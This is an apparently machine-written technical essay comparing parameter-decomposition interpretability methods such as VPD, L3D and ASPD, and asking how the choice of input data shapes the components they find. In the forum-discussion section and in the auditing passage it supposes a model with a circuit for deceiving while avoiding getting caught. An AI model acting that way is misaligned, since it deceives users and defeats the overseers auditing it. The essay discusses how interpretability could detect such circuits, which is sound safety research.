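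Because the reference is chosen at random, the data supply both the inputs and the references. In the network $y=Wx$ with squared distance as $D$, the gradient is $2(Wx-y_r)x^\top$. Its input direction is $x$, and its output direction is the difference between the output and the reference $y_r$. On distribution A, L3D should therefore find $(e_1-e_2)e_1^\top$ and $(e_2-e_1)e_2^\top$, up to length and sign. On B it should find the same expressions with $d_1$ and $d_2$ in place of $e_1$ and $e_2$. On C every output equals its reference, so all the gradients are zero and there is nothing to decompose. The same would happen with a single prompt.

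L3D uses only differences between outputs, so it can overlook changes that matter under ablation. On distribution A, adding a small multiple of $(e_1+e_2)e_1^\top$ to the weights raises both coordinates of the output on $e_1$ equally. To first order, this doesn't change the output's distance from $e_2$, so L3D doesn't detect it. If the data also contained the zero input, L3D could detect the change by comparing the output on $e_1$ with the output on zero.

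This probably matters little in the toy networks. With five features that are each present 5% of the time, 77% of inputs are entirely zero, so most references are close to zero too. It could matter more in a language model, where all the outputs may have a lot in common. Chrisman and colleagues raise the related question of whether a decomposition should include "scaffolding" that is relevant to every output.

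They also suggest choosing the reference deliberately, by replacing the random pairs with pairs of inputs that differ in one behavior, which should isolate the weights responsible for that behavior.

### What L3D found

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four toy networks, using the distribution on which they had trained each network.

| Toy network | Subnetworks allowed | Subnetworks found | Reconstruction error |
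|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | One per feature | 19% |
| Linear combinations of 10 features | 10 | One per feature | 6.4% |
| Linear combinations of 30 features in groups of 5 | 8 | One per group, two unused | not given |
| Squares of 5 features | 5 | One per feature | 32% |

In the second network, the subnetworks gave estimates of the linear combinations' coefficients that correlated well with the true values ($r^2=0.92$). The high error for the squares comes partly from L3D's settings, which kept 10% of the possible combinations of input and subnetwork. With five subnetworks, that is only half a subnetwork per input on average.

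The third network's 30 features fell into six groups, and the features in a group were always present or absent together. L3D found one subnetwork for each group, whereas it had found one for each feature when the features were independent. This looks like an effect of co-occurrence in the data, but L3D had only eight subnetworks available, too few for each of the 30 features to have its own. The network had also trained on the grouped data, which may have changed its weights. Decomposing the same trained network on ungrouped inputs, with at least 30 subnetworks, would separate these explanations.

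Chrisman and colleagues also moved the weights along single subnetworks. This mainly changed the outputs for the corresponding feature, even in the network that computes squares, where a gradient might be expected to mislead. Larger moves also began to affect other outputs, though much less. They suspect gradients work well as long as networks have far more weights than they need, but might fail for networks trained more efficiently.

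The language model experiment decomposed one attention block of a small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, into 100 subnetworks. The fit used 10,000 excerpts of 16 tokens each and left a reconstruction error of 40%. Many subnetworks seemed to correspond to particular phrases. For example, one mattered most on excerpts ending in "Once upon", and another on excerpts ending in "Thank". Such phrases are common in children's stories, and a fit on other text might not give them their own subnetworks.

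They also decomposed part of an image classifier, MobileNet-v3-small, on 10,000 images from the CIFAR-100 dataset. The error was lower, at 23%, but 40% of the subnetworks were never used. The standard version of this classifier was trained on a different dataset, ImageNet. If they decomposed that version, the mismatch might explain some of the unused subnetworks.

None of these experiments tests the subnetworks on a different distribution. To interpret the subnetworks of the two larger models, Chrisman and colleagues used new excerpts and images, but drew them from the same collections as the fitting data.

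### Tying components to activation features

Cao and colleagues' method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD, September 2026), links each subcomponent to a feature in the model's activations. It is based on the idea that a subcomponent should read or write only a few features. Testing this directly would require an intervention for each pair of a subcomponent and a feature, about 604 million pairs for the smallest of their main decompositions, so ASPD builds the link into its design.

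At each token $t$, an encoder reads the activations $r_t$ of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its results. It returns a list of feature activations $a_c(r_t)$, of which an average of 32 per token are nonzero. Feature $c$ also switches subcomponent $c$ on or off:

$$\hat y_t=\sum_c \mathbb 1[a_c(r_t)>0]\,(v_c^\top x_t)\,u_c .$$

Here $x_t$ is the input to the weight matrix and $\hat y_t$ is the reconstruction of its output $y_t=Wx_t$. ASPD minimizes $\lVert y_t-\hat y_t\rVert^2$ together with $\lVert r_t-d(a(r_t))\rVert^2$, where $d$ is a decoder that rebuilds the residual stream from the features. (In practice, Cao and colleagues divide each error by the variance of what it reconstructs.)

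ASPD learns its features and subcomponents together from the same tokens, so one choice of data determines both which features the encoder learns and which outputs the subcomponents have to reproduce. The general definition that Cao and colleagues give also allows the features to come from an existing sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that describes activations in terms of a few features at a time. The autoencoder's training data would then be a second choice. If that data included no French, for example, the features might switch subcomponents on and off poorly in French text, even if the subcomponents had been fitted on French.

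Cao and colleagues fitted each decomposition on 2 billion tokens, taken from OpenWebText (a collection of web pages) for GPT-2 small and from the Pile for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. The developers of Gemma and Qwen haven't released their training data, so the Pile is a substitute. The Pile is mostly English, while Qwen-3-8B handles many languages.

### Fewer constraints from the weights

ASPD doesn't require its subcomponents to sum to the weight matrix, and it doesn't test whether unneeded ones can be present in any combination. This gives the data more influence over the result.

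For the 2×2 identity, no decomposition that meets those two requirements can have an $L_0$ of 1 on three lines. ASPD can do this by using $e_1e_1^\top$, $e_2e_2^\top$ and $d_1d_1^\top$ and switching on only the one that matches the input. The reconstruction is then perfect on $e_1$, $e_2$ and $d_1$, although the three matrices don't sum to the identity. Adding a fourth kind of input would lead to a fourth subcomponent, as long as the limit on the number of subcomponents allowed it. Cao and colleagues allow 24,576 subcomponents, 32 times the input dimension, for the GPT-2 matrix in their main comparison.

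This is the feature splitting that VPD's ablation losses are meant to prevent. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that these losses have valuable properties but leave adapting them to ASPD for future work. When they added VPD's random ablation loss to a transcoder, which they treat as a closely related kind of parameter decomposition, the units became much harder to interpret.

The read direction also remains free on distribution C. This matters because Cao and colleagues edit a model by subtracting $u_cv_c^\top$ from its weights at every token, whether or not the feature is active there.

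### Comparison with VPD

Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to models with up to 8 billion weights, but they decomposed only one matrix in the largest model. They also decomposed a single matrix in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 small, they decomposed one matrix for the comparison with VPD and, separately, all 72 matrices together into 442,368 subcomponents.

In the interpretability test, a language model was given four passages on which one subcomponent was active and one passage on which a different subcomponent was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20.

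| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD, any importance above 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

VPD's subcomponents are close to chance in the two larger models, even with the stricter threshold. However, these VPD runs come from a paper that proposes a competing method. They used the same importance coefficient in all three models, although it is one of the settings VPD is most sensitive to. Adjusting the coefficient automatically during the fit did not improve VPD's results on GPT-2 small or Qwen-3-8B. A longer fit might still help, since the original VPD decomposition used 13 billion tokens and these runs used 2 billion.

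Cao and colleagues tested editing by removing the subcomponents with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature. They took the features from separately trained sparse autoencoders so that the test didn't rely on ASPD's own features. In Qwen-3-8B, the chosen feature's share of the total change was 6.7 times as large as for randomly chosen subcomponents with ASPD, and 0.9 times as large with VPD. But that share was only 5.3% for ASPD and 2.0% for VPD, so nearly all of the change fell on other features with both methods.

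The tests also favor the kind of structure that ASPD is designed to find, because they measure effects on activation features. VPD is designed to preserve the model's final output when any mixture of unneeded subcomponents is removed, and Cao and colleagues don't compare the methods on that goal. Their results are good evidence that ASPD finds recognizable patterns in larger models, but they don't show whether its subcomponents correspond to separate parts of the original weights.

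No one appears to have used APD, L3D or ASPD to decompose the same network on two different datasets, so the last column of the table below gives what their formulas imply. The table also includes the ablation-based methods for comparison.

| Method | What makes a component important on an input | Data used | Expected effect of changing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | Its gradient attribution is among the largest in the batch | Inputs like those used to train the toy networks | Different components, and a different selection for the same input in a different batch |
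| L3D | It accounts for one of the largest parts of the gradients in the batch | Toy inputs, story excerpts or images, each paired with a random reference output | Different directions, through both the inputs and the references |
| ASPD | Its activation feature is switched on | OpenWebText or the Pile | Different features and subcomponents, possibly more of them on more varied data |
| SPD and VPD | Ablating it changes the output | Toy inputs, stories or the Pile | Different subcomponents, importances and alive counts |
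| tPD | Ablating it changes the output | A chosen target set and general text | Different slices or mergers, and different side effects when edited |

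## Whether any input distribution is the right one

In principle, each of these methods can give different components on different data. This matters because no set of inputs is clearly the right one to use. Most researchers have used the training data or something close to it, but at least three other choices are defensible.

In June 2025, on *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan asked Lee Sharkey, who worked on APD, SPD, VPD and tPD, whether APD might return a network's layers as its components. Sharkey answered that it depends on the data. If every neuron is on for every input, the ReLUs change nothing, so a three-layer network just performs three linear transformations, and one component per layer is the best description available. But if half of the inputs activate one half of the neurons and the rest activate the other half, it is better to split each layer in two, because each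 input then uses only three of the six smaller components.

### The training distribution

Braun and colleagues stated APD's aim in terms of the network's training distribution, and SPD and VPD follow the same practice. The papers give little justification for this choice, so the argument for it has to be reconstructed.

Training put the mechanisms into the weights, and it did so in response to particular inputs. Suppose a matrix receives the activations $x_t$ during a training step. Plain gradient descent then changes the matrix by

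$$W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}}=-\eta\sum_t\delta_t\,x_t^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at position $t$. If a direction is perpendicular to every $x_t$, this change has no effect on how the matrix responds to it. So the directions that a fit on training data leaves undetermined are largely those in which training wrote nothing. (This is only approximate for language models, whose optimisers rescale each entry of the gradient, and whose activations shift as the earlier layers change.)

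The frequencies of inputs matter for a similar reason. The training loss is an average over the data, so a network that can't do everything well tends to lose accuracy on rare inputs first. Computing the average number of components per input also requires frequencies, and it seems natural to use those from training.

The models people use have no single training distribution, because developers train them in stages on very different data. They first pretrain a model on a large collection of text. During post-training, they train it further on conversations and on tasks where the model generates much of the text itself and receives rewards.

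A commenter in the forum discussion of VPD raised a related worry, asking whether the method relies on components that affect only a small share of tokens. The commenter guessed that the circuits most worth interpreting affect many. One example was a circuit for a deceptive character trying not to get caught. The model might use this circuit on one token in 10,000 in pretraining, but much more often if it drove dangerous deception after post-training.

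One of the VPD researchers replied that the method can find components used at nearly every position, such as the query and key pair that directs attention to recent tokens. It would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were used at every position of every prompt. The researcher thought this would be much easier if the circuits were not in use almost all the time. Separating two very common circuits should in theory lower the training loss, unless the two are always used together, but it was unclear whether the current method could separate them in practice.

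A simple calculation shows how this incentive fades. Suppose two circuits in one matrix have different read and write directions, and the model uses each at a share $f$ of positions, independently of the other. Giving each circuit its own subcomponent takes $2f$ subcomponents per position on average. If both subcomponents instead mix the two circuits, the model needs both whenever either circuit is in use. Separating the circuits therefore saves

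$$2\big(1-(1-f)^2\big)-2f=2f(1-f)$$

subcomponents per position. The saving is 0.5 at $f=0.5$, about 0.02 at $f=0.99$, and zero at $f=1$. With VPD's importance coefficient of $2\times10^{-4}$, a saving of 0.02 lowers the loss by only 0.000004, which an imperfect optimiser could easily miss.

The circuit's rarity, by contrast, is hardly a problem. If it is used on one token in 10,000, a VPD batch would contain about three uses and the whole fit about 1.3 million. This complicates the case for giving priority to the most recent training stage, because although the deception circuit matters most on post-training data, pretraining text may be the better place to separate it from other circuits that run at the same time.

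Combining the stages requires a mixing ratio, and the training history doesn't determine one. If the model uses the circuit on half of all post-training tokens, including 1% post-training tokens in the fitting data raises the circuit's overall frequency about fiftyfold, from 0.0001 to 0.005. One could weight the stages by tokens, training steps or how far each stage moved the model's parameters, and these could give very different ratios.

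A defender of the training distribution could reply that each stage should be decomposed separately. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to just the difference in weights that fine-tuning produces, and the fine-tuning data would be the natural inputs. This might not be enough for the deception example, because if post-training only made an existing circuit easier to trigger, the difference in weights would contain the new trigger but not the circuit.

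The other main objection is that how often a behavior occurs in training is a poor guide to how much a reader cares about it. Something a model does at one position in a billion may be the most important thing about it for safety, but a fit as long as VPD's would probably contain too few examples to learn it. Adding more examples of the rare behavior is a sensible remedy, but the data would then be chosen to suit the reader's interest and would no longer match the training distribution.

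### The distribution that fits the purpose

Bushnaq and colleagues' practical standard for robustness depends on the ablations and data one will actually use. The same standard could guide the choice of fitting data. They don't extend it this way, but Vigouroux and Sharkey come close when they write that the target data should fully capture the behavior of interest, depending on the application. In tPD the researcher doesn't specify a task or a measure of success, so their purpose affects the decomposition mainly through the choice of inputs.

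Sharkey defended something like this view in the interview. Filan worried that APD would count a car's steering wheel and speedometer as one mechanism, because both are active whenever the car is moving. Sharkey replied that one first has to choose which function of the car to explain. If the function is getting a person from A to B, and the driver doesn't care about the speed, one can remove the speedometer without much effect on the trip. One can also remove the brakes when nobody needs them, which distinguishes them from the engine.

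By this standard, two researchers who decompose the same network for different purposes could find different mechanisms, just as a driver and a mechanic could list different mechanisms for the same car. This is uncomfortable if a network's mechanisms are supposed to be the same no matter who studies it.

The disagreement may be less serious than it sounds. In the hand-worked matrix, the diagonal pair still reproduces the output correctly on axis inputs, though it needs two components where the axis pair needs one. An explanation based on the "wrong" pair would therefore be longer but still correct.

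One of the two researchers can be wrong about inputs outside the fitting data. $P_0$ and $P_5$ are equally good on $e_1$. Both researchers might claim that removing their component leaves all other inputs unaffected, but an experiment on $e_2$ shows that this is false for $P_5$. So letting the purpose determine the data doesn't make every decomposition equally good, provided people test their claims on the inputs those claims cover.

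An auditor who wants to know whether a model ever deceives its users can't select the inputs on which it does so without already knowing much of the answer, so the data should probably be as varied as possible. Filan made a similar point using the example of a car. A mechanic can test the speedometer on a treadmill, where the steering doesn't matter, and someone who never looks at such cases might wrongly treat the speedometer and the steering as one mechanism. Sharkey agreed that finding all the distinct mechanisms requires looking at every case that could distinguish them.

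### Every possible input

The extreme version of this view drops the input distribution and requires components to behave well on every input the network could receive. None of these researchers defends this position, so it is again a reconstruction. VPD's ideal condition covers every permitted mask, but only on inputs from the data, and one could reasonably ask why it shouldn't cover every possible input too.

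There is a good argument for going further and covering all possible inputs. The weights determine what the network does on every input, including those nobody thought to collect, which an attacker may look for. Bushnaq and colleagues want accounts of a network that help predict its behavior on a different distribution from the one they studied. Covering all inputs would also leave no read direction arbitrary, whereas using $e_1$ as the only input leaves the read direction of $P_t$ arbitrary.

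Minimizing an average over inputs requires knowing how often each input occurs, and "every possible input" doesn't specify that. Random inputs also favor particular decompositions, so they aren't a neutral choice. For a linear network like the hand-worked one, random inputs give no reason to split the weights one way instead of another.

In a network with ReLUs, random inputs would favor splitting the weights into individual neurons, the ready-made parts that parameter decomposition was supposed to improve on. For example, if the residual toy network with 100 features and 50 neurons receives random inputs on which all the features are present, each neuron is off about half the time. Splitting the input matrix by feature then requires nearly all 100 pieces on every input, while splitting it by neuron requires only about 25, because one can remove a neuron's incoming weights whenever the neuron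 is off.

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and note that otherwise the network would have no separable parts. This assumption is plausible for ordinary text, since a network has little need for its knowledge of French verbs when processing a passage about golf. It is much less plausible for arbitrary strings of tokens.

Noise is a further problem because an unrestricted adversary can exploit it to break even faithful circuits, as a commenter on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* points out. VPD's remedy is to share ablations across a batch, which works because the loss is an average. If the output had to be right on every input, then for almost any set of ablations there might be some input on which the noise happened to add up. But the batch has to be drawn from some input distribution, so the remedy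 again requires choosing one.

These objections don't rule out a weaker version of the position. One could use natural text to count how many components each input needs, and use much stranger inputs only to check that ablating unneeded components does no harm. tPD already partly separates these roles by using general text to test removals from the intact model. The added check would make a decomposition more trustworthy on unusual inputs, but the natural text would still largely determine how the weights were divided, and someone would have to choose that text.

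### No privileged distribution

The remaining answer is that a component depends on both the weights and the data, so asking for a network's components without specifying the data is an incomplete question. The hand-worked matrix is the best argument for this view, because the better decomposition switches between axis and diagonal at $q=1/2$, and nothing in the matrix itself favors either.

This position is also partly a reconstruction, although Sharkey comes near it. Filan asked him whether APD assumes that a true decomposition exists, or is "constructivist" and looks for the nicest way to divide a network up. Sharkey was undecided. He said that even if he had designed a network, a description with more components than necessary would still be an explanation of it, just a worse one. For networks that nobody designed, he thought researchers may most want the shortest and simplest explanation.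 He also said that in one of APD's toy tasks, the researchers more or less define the minimal set of components, because they choose so much about the data.

Filan also asked which parts of APD were essential and which were just the first thing the researchers tried. Sharkey thought the essential idea was to split a network's parameters into directions in parameter space, which in APD sum to the original parameters. He was keen to replace the gradient scores, as SPD soon did, and was open to other definitions of simplicity, partly because APD's definition treats layers as special. He didn't mention the input distribution in his answer.

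He doubted that description length would single out one best decomposition, even with everything else settled. One has to fix some quantities, such as the acceptable error, before minimizing others, so he expected a range of trade-offs. If that is right, choosing the correct data wouldn't be enough to make the components unique.

Bushnaq and colleagues sound more confident when they call components with the right properties strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. But they add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

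This fourth answer seems to give up much of what made parameter decomposition attractive. Bushnaq and colleagues value the method partly because it derives the form of the computation from the network instead of assuming it in advance. If the data partly determine the components, someone who finds a "deception component" has to wonder whether it reflects how the network works or how they assembled their dataset.

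Components can depend on the data to different degrees. If fitting on web pages, on code and on fiction each yields the same component, that component is probably due mostly to the weights, and it is reasonable to call it part of the network. The axis components fail this test because they disappear on diagonal inputs. Experiments would be needed to determine whether a language model's components pass.

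Persistence across datasets has to be defined carefully. A subcomponent for German can't appear in a fit on Python files, so its absence there is no evidence against it. Comparing datasets is informative when the model uses a mechanism on all of them, but in different proportions or in different combinations with other mechanisms. A component can also persist only because all the datasets share some structure, as happens with the columns of a toy network's first matrix.

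No component is likely to persist on every conceivable input distribution, so one has to choose a range of distributions. That is still a choice about data, but people who disagree about the best single distribution could agree on a range that includes all their candidates.

### A test of persistence

A suitable test would decompose one trained model, such as the four-layer Pile model, on different data while keeping passage length, number of tokens, number of available subcomponents and loss coefficients the same. The first comparison could be between the unmodified Pile and a version that is half code. Both contain every kind of document, so no mechanism would be missing entirely. Later comparisons could remove whole categories of document. In each comparison, the two sets of decompositions should reconstruct the model about equally well.

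Each dataset needs several runs from different random starting points. Five runs on each of two datasets give 20 pairs of runs that share a dataset and 25 that don't. For each pair, one would match every subcomponent that is alive on both datasets with the most similar one in the other run, then average the similarities. If the data matter, this average should be lower for pairs from different datasets. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, one could recompute it for all 126 ways of dividing the ten runs into two groups of five. If the data had no effect, the true grouping would have the largest gap with a probability of about 0.8%.

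The test needs both plain cosine similarity and the data-weighted version, with weights from each dataset in turn. Together they distinguish several outcomes.

| Similarity across datasets, relative to runs on the same data | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Plain and weighted both as high | The component persists |
| Plain lower, weighted as high on both datasets | The components differ mainly in directions that neither dataset uses much |
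| Weighted as high on only one dataset | They agree on one dataset's activations and differ on the other's |
| Plain and weighted both lower | The data changed how the fit divides the weights |

Before accepting the last interpretation, one should also compare sums of subcomponents, in case one run merged what another kept separate. Reporting read and write vectors separately for each type of matrix would help, because Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that some vectors can drift without changing the model's behavior, including the write vectors of the matrix leading into a layer's neurons and the read vectors of the matrix leading out. Running the same test on a model with random weights would show how much persistence comes from the data alone.

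VPD runs on the same data agree so little that a further drop caused by changing the data would be hard to detect. Whole subcomponents have an average similarity of 0.283 after fitting, compared with 0.012 before it. The 0.283 average could mean that every subcomponent matches moderately well, or that about 27% match perfectly and the rest match no better than chance. In the second case, one could test only the subcomponents that reliably reappear on the same data and count how many also reappear on other data.

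None of the papers on these decomposition methods appears to report such a test. Vigouroux and Sharkey come closest with their two checks on the Python decomposition, but they never changed the non-target data. They also reported vector similarities for different starting points but counts of strong matches for different prompts, so it is hard to tell whether changing the prompts had a larger effect than changing the starting point.

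Vigouroux and Sharkey cite two studies in which the training data affected which features sparse autoencoders found. Muhamed and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on selected subdomains to find rare concepts that autoencoders trained on broad data miss. O'Neill and colleagues (2025) trained them only on clinical text so that more of their units could go to features of that domain. Parameter components may not behave the same way, though. An autoencoder has a limited number of units to distribute, whereas VPD left most of its available subcomponents unused on the Pile. VPD's subcomponents also have to add up to the network's weights, while an autoencoder's units don't.

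A first version of the persistence test could use the superposition network with five features, which would take little compute. SPD recovers nearly the same components on this network from every starting point, so even a small effect of the data should be visible. Fitting SPD to the same trained weights at feature probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 would test the earlier prediction that a two-piece split replaces the five columns above a probability of about 0.31.
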